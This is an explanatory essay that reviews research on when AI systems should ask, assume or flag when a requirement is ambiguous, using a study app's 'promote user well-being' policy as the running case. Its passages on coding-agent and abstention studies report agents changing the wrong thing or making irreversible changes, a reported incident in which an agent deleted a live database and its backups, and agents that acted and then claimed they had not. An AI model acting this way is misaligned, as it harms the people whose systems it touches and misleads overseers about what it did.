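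Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked no questions but scored higher than the methods that did. It often answered several interpretations at once, for instance by listing every actor who had played Santa. The scoring did not penalise long answers, but covering several interpretations can still be a sensible way to give information. It works less well for actions, since the student can't both study until 6 and get a night's sleep.

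The main weakness of these experiments is that language models simulated the users. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations, which is reassuring for questions about films but is little evidence about conversations with a frightened student. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only with a follow-up.

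### Why models seldom ask

A system can recognise that a request is ambiguous and still not ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether each one was ambiguous. When simply given the questions, however, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less.

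The gap is real, but "knowing" may overstate the models' ability to detect ambiguity. Most were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so some of their success came from calling almost anything ambiguous. Answering without asking for clarification may also have been reasonable, since a wrong guess about trivia does little harm and the user can easily correct it. The models were also old, and included Claude 3.5, Qwen2.5 and GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1.

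Newer models also seem to ask too little. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, two versions of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 on 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory. It made the goal, context or constraints of each task ambiguous, or left them out. Each model worked in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. On the incomplete tasks, agents asked for clarification in 8.5–10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. The harness made more difference than the model, so a company that wants its assistant to ask more should look at the harness as well.

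The results for constraints matter most for a well-being policy, because such a policy constrains how the assistant may help. With full instructions, agents completed the task without breaking a constraint in 76.5% of runs. With ambiguous constraints, they completed nearly as many tasks, but only 33.7% of runs both finished the task and respected the constraints. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the agents' questions would have raised success by 24 points when the goal was missing but only about 3 points when the constraints were unclear, largely because agents rarely asked about constraints. The student's goal of four hours of flashcards is clear, and an agent like these would probably start the quiz without asking about the well-being policy.

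Training can make models more selective about when they ask for clarification. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) rewarded a small model for asking about ambiguous questions and penalised it for asking about clear ones. They also rewarded it when the user's reply made the correct answer more likely. On a set of questions about financial tables, the trained model asked about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. With only a standard prompt, the same base model had asked about clear questions more often than ambiguous ones (about 41% versus 33%).

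Even the trained model would often ask for clarification unnecessarily, because only 16% of the questions in that dataset are ambiguous. Out of 100 questions, it would ask for clarification on about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, so about three in five of its clarification requests would be unnecessary. A study app would have the same problem if most of its users' requests were as simple as one for ten flashcards at four in the afternoon.

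Asking more often does not necessarily help. In Deng, Li and colleagues' *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an untrained model asked 4.2 questions per task on behalf of a customer-service agent, and the agent's success rate fell slightly, from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, the model asked 1.3 questions per task and success rose to 17.8%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) used a detector that reads a model's internal activity to decide when to ask. In dialogues, 74–88% of its interventions came at suitable moments, compared with 54–58% for random ones, but the result on the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance was negative.

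The system also has to identify what it is unsure about. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents rate their confidence in the next action separately from their doubt about whether the request was complete, and ask for clarification only when that doubt was high. Compared with a single confidence rating, this improved a combined score for asking when necessary and not asking otherwise by 73% on one benchmark, across five models including GPT-5.1. At 2 a.m., the study app's assistant might have little doubt about which flashcard to show next or what the student wants, but be quite unsure what the company's policy requires, which neither of Matsnev's ratings covers.

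### What OpenAI tells its models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI gives its models guidance similar to the value-of-information rule. They should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question. A model should first look for the missing information in the conversation or other trusted sources. It should usually attempt the task and say what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too harmful or the task is too unclear. OpenAI also suggests replacing a trivial question with an assumption that the user can correct.

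In one of its examples, a user asks about colleges in Rochester, and the model should assume she means Rochester, New York, and mention that there are others. In another, she wants a Valentine's card for her husband, and the model should first ask about the tone and any special memories. This fits the rule, because a wrong guess about Rochester takes one more message to correct, while almost any card written without those details would be generic and of little use.

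OpenAI also warns that too many requests for confirmation can train people to approve everything automatically. If the study app asked "Are you sure?" before every late session, the student would soon tap "yes" without reading, and the assistant could learn nothing from her answer.

Under the October 2026 rewrite, a model should consult its memories as well as the conversation for context, according to Newsroom America. If the student told the assistant at midnight that she had slept all afternoon, it shouldn't ask about her sleep again at 2 a.m.

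### When there is no intention to discover

These methods assume that somebody already has a definite intention. In REVOIR's question-answering task, the simulated user's instructions include "You know what you meant." Deng and colleagues reward a question for moving the model's beliefs towards the user's true goal, so they can't calculate the reward unless the user has one. This assumption is reasonable for someone asking about a film. But if the study app's author never thought about all-night sessions, the author has no earlier intention about them for a question to uncover.

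Asking can still be worthwhile. The 0.7 would then be the estimated probability that the author, if asked, would choose reading A, and the calculation would stay the same. The answer would count because the author has the authority to decide, even though they had no reading in mind before being asked.

A decision made on the spot may depend heavily on how the question is worded. The requirement's author might answer "Should the assistant let students damage their health?" differently from "Should the assistant overrule an adult?", even if both questions are about the same case. A system that drafts such questions could therefore influence the policy it is asking about. It should describe the case neutrally and give the main consideration on each side.

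The calculation is more misleading when several authors disagree. Suppose ten people approved the policy, seven with reading A in mind and three with reading B. A system might again assign probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but even if it knew what all ten people thought, it might still not know what the policy requires. If it asked one of them at random, it would hear A 70% of the time, but would learn only that person's reading. If it maximised its expected score, it would always follow the seven, which amounts to majority rule, although nobody had agreed to that. The company needs a procedure for settling the disagreement, such as a vote or a person with the final say, and the system should ask whoever that procedure makes responsible.

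Benchmarks that score a system against one intended result can't show how well it would handle such a disagreement. A high score on ADAPT shows that an assistant can find out whether someone drinks dairy milk, but not that it would notice that a company had never decided whether to prioritize users' sleep or their self-direction.

### Asking the author or asking the student

The policy's author and the student can answer different questions.

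| Question | Can the student settle it? | Can the author settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| When did she last sleep? | Yes | No |
| Would she accept stopping at 3? | Yes | No |
| Does an informed adult's choice outweigh her sleep under the policy? | Only if the policy leaves this to users | Yes |
| Would staying up be good for her? | Partly | No |

The student may misjudge how well she will think at 9 a.m., and the author has no special knowledge of what is good for her. If the author decides that informed adults may choose for themselves, the student's answer determines what the assistant should do.

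Without that decision, asking the student what the policy means would be a mistake, because she has an interest in the answer and the company's instructions outrank hers. The October 2025 Model Spec tells models not to let lower-ranking messages influence how they interpret higher-ranking principles. If she writes "promoting my well-being means doing what I say", the assistant shouldn't treat that as settling what the policy means. If she writes that she slept until 1 a.m., the assistant should take this into account, because it may change what the policy requires, though not what the policy means.

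The student may also have a reason to lie. In an assistance game, the user and the assistant want the same result, so the user gains nothing by misleading it. But if the student suspects that admitting to 30 hours awake will end the session, she may say that she had a nap. An assistant that uses her answers to overrule her will get less reliable answers. In the example with two readings, a question is worth nothing once the answers are right only 70% of the time. The assistant would get more honest answers if it told her, truthfully, that it wanted the information to plan the session and that the decision was hers.

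The student's answer helps with only one night. If the author's answer is worth 3 points each time it applies, it is worth 1,200 points over 400 sessions. Before launch, a meeting of everyone who approved the policy could easily be worth the trouble. At 2 a.m., when the author is asleep, the assistant would do better to act on a provisional reading and leave a note.

### A useless question and a good one

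Suppose the assistant asks the student, "What does well-being mean to you?" She might say "being happy" or "not failing", but the assistant would probably offer her a one-hour session either way. The question is therefore useless, and it would be irritating at that hour. Asking "Do you want me to look after your well-being?" is no better, since almost everybody would say yes.

"When did you last sleep?" is a much better question. Suppose a fifth of the students who ask for a session at 2 a.m. have already slept that evening. For them, quizzing until 6 a.m. is worth 10 points and an hour's session is worth 6. For everyone else, quizzing until 6 a.m. is worth 5 points and an hour is worth 8. Without asking, the assistant should offer everyone an hour, which averages 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.6 points. If it asks, it can quiz the rested students until 6 a.m. and offer the others an hour, which averages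 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4 points. Asking adds 0.8 points on average, which probably outweighs the effort of typing a few words.

A system could ask many other questions about the same night. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a user who requests an image of a family having breakfast, where the assistant could ask what they are eating or about almost any other detail. The paper's method values each question by the result of asking it and then acting. Models trained this way with simulated users also asked better questions of real people. However, a person can look at an image and see whether it is what she wanted, while the student won't know at 2:01 whether the assistant asked the right question.

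The same test applies to questions for the author. Asked "What do you mean by well-being?", the author might reply "students' health and happiness", which leaves both readings open. A better question describes a case where the readings lead to different responses: "An adult wants to study until 6 before an exam at 9. The assistant has told her once how losing sleep may affect her recall, and she still wants to continue. Should it quiz her?" The author can answer yes or no without a theory of well-being, and either answer rules out one of the readings. A follow-up could ask which facts would reverse the decision, such as a second night without sleep, so that the assistant doesn't have to ask again for each slightly different student.

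## When a system should assume a reading

The student wants her flashcards now, but the policy's author can't answer a question about late sessions until morning. Whatever the assistant does in the meantime fits some readings of the policy better than others. Even if it refuses, it is following the reading that puts her sleep first.

Even if the author were always available to answer questions, a system would still need to make assumptions, because people leave out more than they realise. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) studied code that language models wrote for 180 incompletely described programming tasks. The code for every task contained at least two unstated assumptions, and the average was 3.8. One prompt asked for two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's seven lines of code made three choices that the prompt didn't mention: they returned the numbers' positions instead of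 the numbers, stopped at the first pair, and returned an empty list if there was no pair.

*HiddenLens* (2026) distinguishes hidden assumptions, which a requirement needs but doesn't mention, from unclear wording. The study app's policy has both problems. "Well-being" is unclear, and the policy doesn't specify how much an adult's own choice should count.

Many assumptions are harmless. *Position* (2026), a paper on natural and formal languages, separates details a speaker cares about, perhaps without having thought of them, from details she doesn't care about. The company almost certainly doesn't mind which flashcard comes first, but it might mind all-night sessions a great deal once somebody mentioned them.

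### Silent and stated assumptions

Nobody can correct an assumption that the assistant doesn't state. The assistant could tell the student, "I'll assume you've slept normally this week and want to decide for yourself when to stop. Tell me if that's wrong."

AI systems mostly assume a reading without saying so. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions and gave them to three "deep research" agents, which search for sources and write long reports. When the researchers removed every type of detail they were studying, the agents showed no sign of noticing in 48–93% of runs, depending on the agent and the benchmark. GPT-5.4 with search tools asked for clarification in 13–18% of runs, and the other two agents in 2% or fewer.

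The reports' citations stayed about as accurate as before, so a report could look sound while answering a different question. One question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the agent wrote mostly about people who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

In three of four conditions, answers that stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the worst gaps. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about whether stating an assumption helps. The main reason to state an assumption is to let a reader correct it, but they scored each answer before any reader could.

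Wu built a tool for that purpose. It has the model list its assumptions next to the code, with alternatives for each. If a developer sees that the model chose MD5, an insecure way to store passwords, she can switch to a better method and the tool rewrites only the affected lines. But the lists are unreliable. When Wu compared them with a reference list of decisions, the best open-source setup had an F1 score of 0.66, where 1 would mean no omissions and no false entries. A company shouldn't assume that a model has listed every assumption it made.

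A complete list wouldn't help the student anyway. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec tells models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and that is a good test of what to mention. By that test, the system should mention her recent sleep but not the order of the flashcards.

### Four ways to choose a default

The simplest default is to assume the most likely reading, and language models already tend to do this. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested three models on building instructions that left out details. When the speaker relied on context to fill the gaps, GPT chose the reading that fit the context in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%. The models still tended to choose that reading, though less consistently, with a speaker who meant her words literally.

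The most likely reading is a good default if all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose they aren't. Reading A, that the assistant should respect the student's choice, again has a probability of 0.7, and reading B, that it should protect her sleep, has 0.3. The right action still scores 10 points. Sending her to bed when A is correct scores 0, but quizzing her until 6 when B is correct now scores −20, because she can't get the night back.

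| Action | If A is correct | If B is correct | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz her until 6 (act on A) | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Urge sleep (act on B) | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Offer one more hour | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the assistant has only the first two actions to choose from, it should act on B, although A is more than twice as likely. In general, if the right action is worth g and wrongly acting on A costs L, A is the better choice only when its probability p satisfies

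p > (g + L) / (2g + L).

With g = 10 and L = 20, the threshold is 0.75. It drops to 0.5 if L is 0 and rises to about 0.92 if L is 100.

The result depends heavily on the penalty of 20. With A at 0.7, quizzing her becomes the better choice again if the penalty is below about 13. A penalty of 20 is probably too high for a healthy 19-year-old who has slept normally this week, but it may be too low for someone who has been awake for two nights.

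The assistant could also look for an action that is acceptable on every plausible reading, such as offering one more hour. A figure like 0.7 is only a guess, but in the table the hour is the best choice whenever A's probability is between 0.2 and about 0.93. The weakness of this method is that each additional plausible reading can rule out more actions. Even the hour is ruled out if the author might have wanted no studying at all after midnight.

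A related method is to choose the reading whose errors are easiest to undo. OpenAI lists minimising irreversible actions among the considerations its models should weigh against finishing a task quickly. The assistant could start quizzing the student and ask her again at 3 whether she wants to stop, instead of committing to continue until 6. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, since she can't make up missed revision once the exam starts at 9.

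AI agents don't reliably take this precaution unprompted. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 69 kinds of maintenance task, with instructions ranging from precise to vague, such as a reference to "the old one" where several things fitted. In 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the user intended. They were almost as willing to act when told that the task was on a shared system where mistakes would be permanent. The usual requests for permission were switched off, so only the agents' own judgement could restrain them. In a real incident that year, an agent working on a test system at the company PocketOS reportedly deleted the live database and its backups.

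If the assistant could trust its estimates, it could choose by expected result alone, since that already accounts for how likely each reading is and how hard its mistakes are to repair. When the estimates are guesses, it is safer to look for an action that is acceptable on every reading or easy to undo. In the student's case, that favours the extra hour.

### Defaults in contract law

Courts have to choose a default when a contract doesn't cover the point in dispute. They usually choose a majoritarian default, the term most parties would have agreed on. For instance, if two American businesses agree on a sale but forget to set a price, a court can supply a reasonable one.

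In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes instead choose a term that at least one party would dislike. They called this a penalty default, and its purpose is to make people reveal what they know or write their own term. If the same businesses forget the quantity, American courts generally won't enforce the sale, which gives both sides a strong reason to write the quantity down. They can do that far more easily than a judge can guess it later.

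A majoritarian default for the study app would be whatever most companies with such a policy would want, perhaps warning the student once about sleep and then letting them decide. This is reasonable if the author forgot about late sessions. But drafters sometimes leave a gap on purpose because they can't agree, and then any definite default gives one side something the other hadn't agreed to.

A penalty default works well before launch. The system that turns the policy into rules could leave night sessions switched off until the author decides how to handle them. This inconveniences the author, who can fix it by adding a sentence to the policy. At 2 a.m., the same default would penalize the student, who can't rewrite the policy. The assistant could use a milder penalty default and assume she hasn't slept unless she says she has. That would give a rested student a reason to speak up but, like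 a direct question, it would also give a tired student a reason to lie about having slept.

Some gaps have no term that is best for everyone. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, gives the example of the contract price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. He explores filling such gaps with terms that favour the stronger party, as a real bargain would have done. This would be a bad rule for the study app, because the policy is supposed to protect students. The company has nearly all the bargaining power, so the default would favour whatever kept students subscribed.

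### An AI system's objective as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the objective a developer gives an AI system has gaps for much the same reasons a contract does. Nobody can foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and some conditions are impossible to write down precisely. People also leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later. Mistakes in the objective are therefore routine, and better engineering won't eliminate them.

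In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, a robot that earns rewards only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase that appears in its path. A person who earns a fee for each box will walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems also need to draw on norms outside their stated objectives. They don't recommend building in a fixed list of norms, because the right behavior depends on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to the patients.

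Outside norms can fill many gaps in the study app's policy. They imply, for example, that the assistant shouldn't tell the student's parents she is still up, though the policy doesn't mention parents.

The analogy has limits, some of which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge. Developers don't bargain with their systems, and it is hard to see how damages or a lost reputation would apply to a machine. A worker also has her own interests, whereas an AI system is supposed to share its developer's goal.

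The more serious problem for well-being is that the assistant most needs outside norms on questions where people don't share them. Most people agree about vases, but families disagree about whether a student should study all night. The parties to a contract can take such a dispute to court, but He and colleagues object that AI models lack a comparable check. The student who lives with the result also had no part in writing the policy.

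### Values without a common scale

The calculation with unequal harms used the same point scale for both readings. A shared scale makes sense if the assistant is guessing what the author meant, since one author could in principle score every outcome. It makes less sense if A and B are rival views about what is good for the student, because there is no obvious way to compare 10 points on a view that ranks self-direction first with 10 points on a view that ranks health first.

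MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, examine this problem. Suppose a view determines only how large the differences between options are relative to one another. Multiplying all its scores by a positive number k then leaves the view unchanged, but it can change the expected result. The gap between quizzing the student and urging sleep is 10 points on A and 30 on B, so quizzing wins if

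0.7 × 10 > 0.3 × 30k,

which means k < 0.78. Neither view determines what k should be.

One response, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the view one finds most credible and ignore the rest. This needs no common scale, but it depends on how one counts views. Someone who gives utilitarianism 60% credence and a rival theory 40% should follow utilitarianism. If she learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives each 30%, she should switch to the rival, even if both versions recommend the same action. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed counting versions as one theory only if they could never lead to different choices. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person might then have to follow a theory she gives 2% credence, even if she gives 1% to each of 98 versions of another theory. A system that listed dozens of readings of "promote user well-being" would have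 the same problem.

MacAskill and colleagues recommend adding up expected value where views are comparable and treating the views somewhat like voters where they aren't. If the views only rank the options, the Borda rule gives an option one point for each option a view ranks below it, weighted by that view's probability. In the student's case, quizzing until 6 gets 1.4 points, the extra hour 1.0 and sleep 0.6. If the views also include the relative sizes of the differences between options, one can rescale each view's scores to have the same variance across the options and then average them. The extra hour then scores highest at 0.51, against 0.22 for quizzing and −0.74 for sleep.

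The Borda rule doesn't account for the hour's main advantage, which is that it is nearly the best option on both views. MacAskill and colleagues describe a woman torn between a life of pleasure and a life of self-realisation, who can have almost all of both by giving up one cocktail and one morning of contemplation. They think she should clearly take the compromise. That seems right, and she can see that it's the better choice without knowing the exact exchange rate between pleasure and self-realisation.

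All the methods that avoid comparing values across theories face a further objection. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that they can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person finds at all credible. This should worry a company whose assistant makes thousands of such choices.

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins suggests assigning the values instead by asking how much the decision-maker would want each option if a given theory were true. The answers all express one person's desires, so they are easier to compare. The company behind the study app would have to judge how much a user's lost night of sleep would matter to it if health came first, and compare that with how much a thwarted choice would matter to it if self-direction came first.

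### Whose choice it is

If the assistant makes that judgement itself, a critic could object that it is writing the policy instead of applying it. The objection has some force, because an assistant that quietly applies one reading to 100,000 students has in effect made a policy that nobody at the company approved.

But the assistant can't avoid choosing, and the author's authority doesn't determine what it should choose. Stone (2026), in *Democratic Defaults*, cites the legal scholar Richard Craswell's similar argument that theories basing contract law on the morality of promising can't establish how courts should fill gaps. Stone adds that when the requirements of justice are uncertain, the parties to a contract usually have considerable freedom to settle the matter themselves. By similar reasoning, the assistant should prefer a default that leaves the student room to decide.

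The assistant can assume a reading without taking over the author's role if it states its assumption, applies it provisionally and accepts correction. It would take over that role if it presented its own reading as the meaning of the policy, or kept to it after the author had decided otherwise. OpenAI describes its own defaults as a "best guess" that others can override, and makes some harder to override than others. For example, context alone can change a model's tone, but only an explicit instruction can change its default of objectivity. Similarly, the study app could let the assistant adjust the difficulty of its questions freely, but require a decision from the author before the assistant changes how much weight it gives an adult's choice.

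The opposite complaint is that an assistant is useless if it always defers, since it would turn away every student who asked while the author was asleep. Asking for approval often may not help either, because people can get used to approving everything. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts, although most of those actions may have deserved approval.

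Deferring prevents some harm. In Ji and colleagues' tests, acting more often went with more apparent successes but also with more changes to the wrong thing. How readily the assistant assumes a reading should therefore depend on the consequences of a mistake. It can pick the next flashcard without comment, and it can offer the student another hour if it states its assumption. If she has been awake for two nights, it should act on the reading that protects her health, even if the requirement's author probably meant the other one.

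## When a system should flag the ambiguity

If the assistant offers the student an hour of quizzing and tells nobody, the policy will be just as unclear the next night. A flag is a recorded notice that a requirement has several readings, sent to someone with authority to choose between them. A system can keep working after it flags an ambiguity, since the flag is mainly for later cases, whereas a system that asks has to wait for an answer and one that abstains stops the work.

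Some systems combine these responses. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a tool that turns a company's policy into formal logic and checks an AI model's answers against it. Several models translate each answer into logic. If the translations differ too much, the tool marks the result as ambiguous and gives no verdict, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. AWS also wants developers of live apps to ask the user what she meant.

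### What a useful flag contains

A note saying only that "well-being" is unclear would give the policy's author nothing to decide. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* describes a better record, with up to two competing interpretations and up to two scenarios that show how they differ in practice.

The most important part of a flag is the scenarios in which interpretations of the requirement disagree. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic five times. A program then searched for situations in which the translations disagreed, and found them for 12 requirements. For example, two requirements set thresholds for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, and the translations disagreed about a flow of exactly 200.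 An engineer can decide what should happen at 200 much faster than whether the requirement is ambiguous.

In a separate test, Hall and Eiers had a model correct its own wrong answers about what the machine must do. After correction, 80.0% of its answers were right when it was told which requirements it had violated, and 98.5% were right when it was also shown a situation in which its answer failed. Policy authors will probably also find a concrete case easier to work with.

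A flag also needs to state what the system is doing in the meantime and who can decide. Here is a complete one for the study app:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Phrase | "Promote user well-being" |
| Reading A | Respect an informed adult's choice about her own night |
| Reading B | Protect her sleep, even if she objects |
| Case on which they differ | At 2 a.m. an adult asks for a quiz until 6, before an exam at 9. She has slept normally this week. The assistant has told her once how losing sleep may affect her recall, and she still wants to continue. On A, it quizzes her until 6. On B, it stops at 3. |
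| Applied for now | Offer one hour. If she wants more, follow A unless she seems unwell. |
| Who can decide | The head of product, who approved the policy |

The phrase has dozens of readings, but the flag lists only two because two are enough to show the decision the head of product has to make. The flag also leaves out the student's name and messages, which the head of product doesn't need.

### Missed ambiguities and false alarms

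A system can only flag ambiguity that it detects. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) compared ten OpenAI and Anthropic models with three human evaluators, who had agreed on the faults in 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Each model judged the requirements 100 times. In a typical run, Claude Opus 4.7 missed half of the ambiguous requirements and called a third of the clear ones ambiguous. The false alarm rate ranged from 11% to 78% between runs, partly because a single requirement changes the rate a lot in such a small set. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 found 47% of faults of all kinds, while GPT-5.5, released eight months later, found 30%.

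The older models that Yang and colleagues tested tended to flag too much. Claude 3.5 noticed nearly every ambiguous requirement, but only about half of the requirements it flagged were ambiguous. A model that flagged everything would do equally well if half of all requirements were ambiguous. On one set of tasks, Claude 3.5 noticed 98% of the ambiguities in sentence structure, but in about three quarters of those cases it didn't identify the phrase that caused the ambiguity, which is the first thing a flag should include.

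Like unnecessary questions, false alarms are a bigger problem when few requirements are ambiguous. Let π be the share that are, r the fraction of those that a system flags, and f the fraction of clear requirements that it flags by mistake. The share of its flags that are correct is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 20 of the 200 sentences in a policy are ambiguous, and the system performs like Opus 4.7, flagging half of the ambiguous sentences (r) and a third of the clear ones (f). It will send the author 70 flags, of which 10 are correct, and miss the other 10 ambiguous sentences.

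Some false alarms are real ambiguities that hardly matter. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) lists these among the causes of its detector's mistakes. A system can avoid many of them by flagging an ambiguity only when it can describe a plausible case on which the readings differ.

That filter won't catch readings the system never produces. Hall and Eiers's method depends on a model giving different translations, but a model biased toward one reading might translate "promote user well-being" into the same limit on study time five times in a row. Their requirements were also mostly about numbers and machine states, which are easier to express in logic than what is good for a student.

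Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, found that models can fail to recognise when a rule needs judgement, an error that is especially hard to discover. Four models sorted rules into those that a fixed check can settle, such as whether a firm sent a disclosure within three days, and those that need judgement, such as whether a conflict of interest is "material". They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but their chance-corrected agreement fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on text from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance. On a set of rules for an AI agent, GPT-4o labelled 71% of the rules that need judgement as checkable, compared with only 1% on the regulatory text.

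Rhodes suggests that rules for agents look mechanical because they name data fields, such as "customer_consent_logged". A study app with a field called "wellbeing_promoted" would encourage the same mistake. When a model wrongly labels a rule as checkable, the rule never reaches a person who could object. A language model helped assign the correct labels in Rhodes's study, so the percentages are less certain than the pattern.

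### Too many alerts

People may start ignoring flags if a system raises too many, which is a risk for a company that prefers false alarms to misses because a person can dismiss a bad flag in seconds. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that software sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

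Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per appointment. At that rate, two more reminders would cut acceptance by about half. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But clinicians did not respond less to new reminders as the months passed, so the number of reminders and their repetition seem to matter more than familiarity.

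These are correlations, and clinicians are often right to reject an alert. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital where a new system produced 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to send 75% fewer alerts.

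The head of product at a study app has more time than a doctor in the middle of an appointment, so the numbers may not carry over. The finding about repetition still suggests that if 400 students make the same request, the system should send one flag with a running count instead of 400 flags. It should also list first the flags that affect the most students or could do the most harm.

### Whether agents stop when they should

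Sometimes flagging an ambiguity isn't enough, and the system should stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can tell when to do this, using 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing from an approved 2024 policy. It should stop in the version where the year is 2024 in the file's own data but 2025 in the official register.

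An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair entirely right, so caution alone can't earn a good score. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models acted in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and held back in 59.1% of the tasks where they should have held back. Where the instruction left the intended action ambiguous, no model got more than 53.3% of pairs right.

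Developers have since released stronger models, but greater ability may not fix the problem, because the models that were better at completing tasks in these tests were not generally better at holding back. The agents also refused about as often when an action would change something (63.0% of responses) as when they only had to report information (62.0%). A company that wants its assistant to be more careful with irreversible actions will probably have to build in that caution.

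In 17.8% of the runs in which agents should have held back, they took no harmful action but didn't say that anything was wrong, so the people responsible for the instruction would not have learned that it needed fixing. In another 2.6%, the agent acted and then claimed that it had not. The entry "Applied for now" in a flag should therefore come from a log of what the assistant did, not only from the assistant's own account.

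Liu and colleagues count refusing and asking as equally correct, and every task in their benchmark has a right answer about whether to stop. The student's request has no such answer, and the benchmark gives no separate credit for a response that offers her an hour, states an assumption and sends a flag.

### Combining the three responses

A system that converts a policy into rules should flag ambiguous wording and ask the author about it while the author is still available. Recent studies support this. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) used a language model to translate Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, into PROLEG, a programming language for legal rules. The model recovered much of the law's structure, but sometimes simplified or added to it in ways that changed the scope of key terms. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which converts AI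 policies into machine-readable rules, warns that ambiguous wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules. The Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that conversions of American benefits policy were better when the logic was simple and the prompts were detailed. All three call for people to check the results.

The number of flags may be manageable at this stage. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), a language model marked 312 ambiguities in 20 Greek laws, or about 16 per law. A drafter could review 16 in an afternoon, especially if each came with a case.

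The company should let software clarify units and dates, but leave value-laden terms unconverted until the policy's author has decided what they mean. AWS's tool can rewrite a policy's definitions to make ambiguous results rarer, and a person then reviews the changes. This works well when the tool has misinterpreted "2 years" of employment as 2 months instead of 24. With "well-being", the same procedure would stop the warnings by choosing a reading, and a busy reviewer might accept it as a technical fix. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a similar concern about Kevin Newsom, an American judge who used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". This use assumes that there is one correct answer.

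A system that judges sessions in bulk should apply a stated default reading and flag the ambiguity. It can also limit the damage from a poor default by judging each session on both readings. If the readings lead to different verdicts on 300 of 10,000 sessions, the other 9,700 verdicts stand whichever reading the author chooses. The system can mark the 300 as provisional, send one flag that covers them all, and revise only those if the author rejects the default.

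The assistant that serves the student should take a reversible action or ask her a brief question, then flag the ambiguity. At 2 a.m. it asks when she last slept. She has had a normal week, so it offers to help for an hour and tells her what it is assuming. At 3 she wants to continue, and it does. In the morning the head of product finds the flag, chooses reading A and adds a sentence about informed adults to the policy. The system that reviews past sessions then confirms its provisional verdicts.

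If the head of product chooses B instead, the answer can help later students but comes too late for this one, who has already lost a night's sleep. That delay is acceptable for a healthy student who made an informed choice, but not for one with chest pains after two nights awake. The assistant should stop that student's quiz at once.

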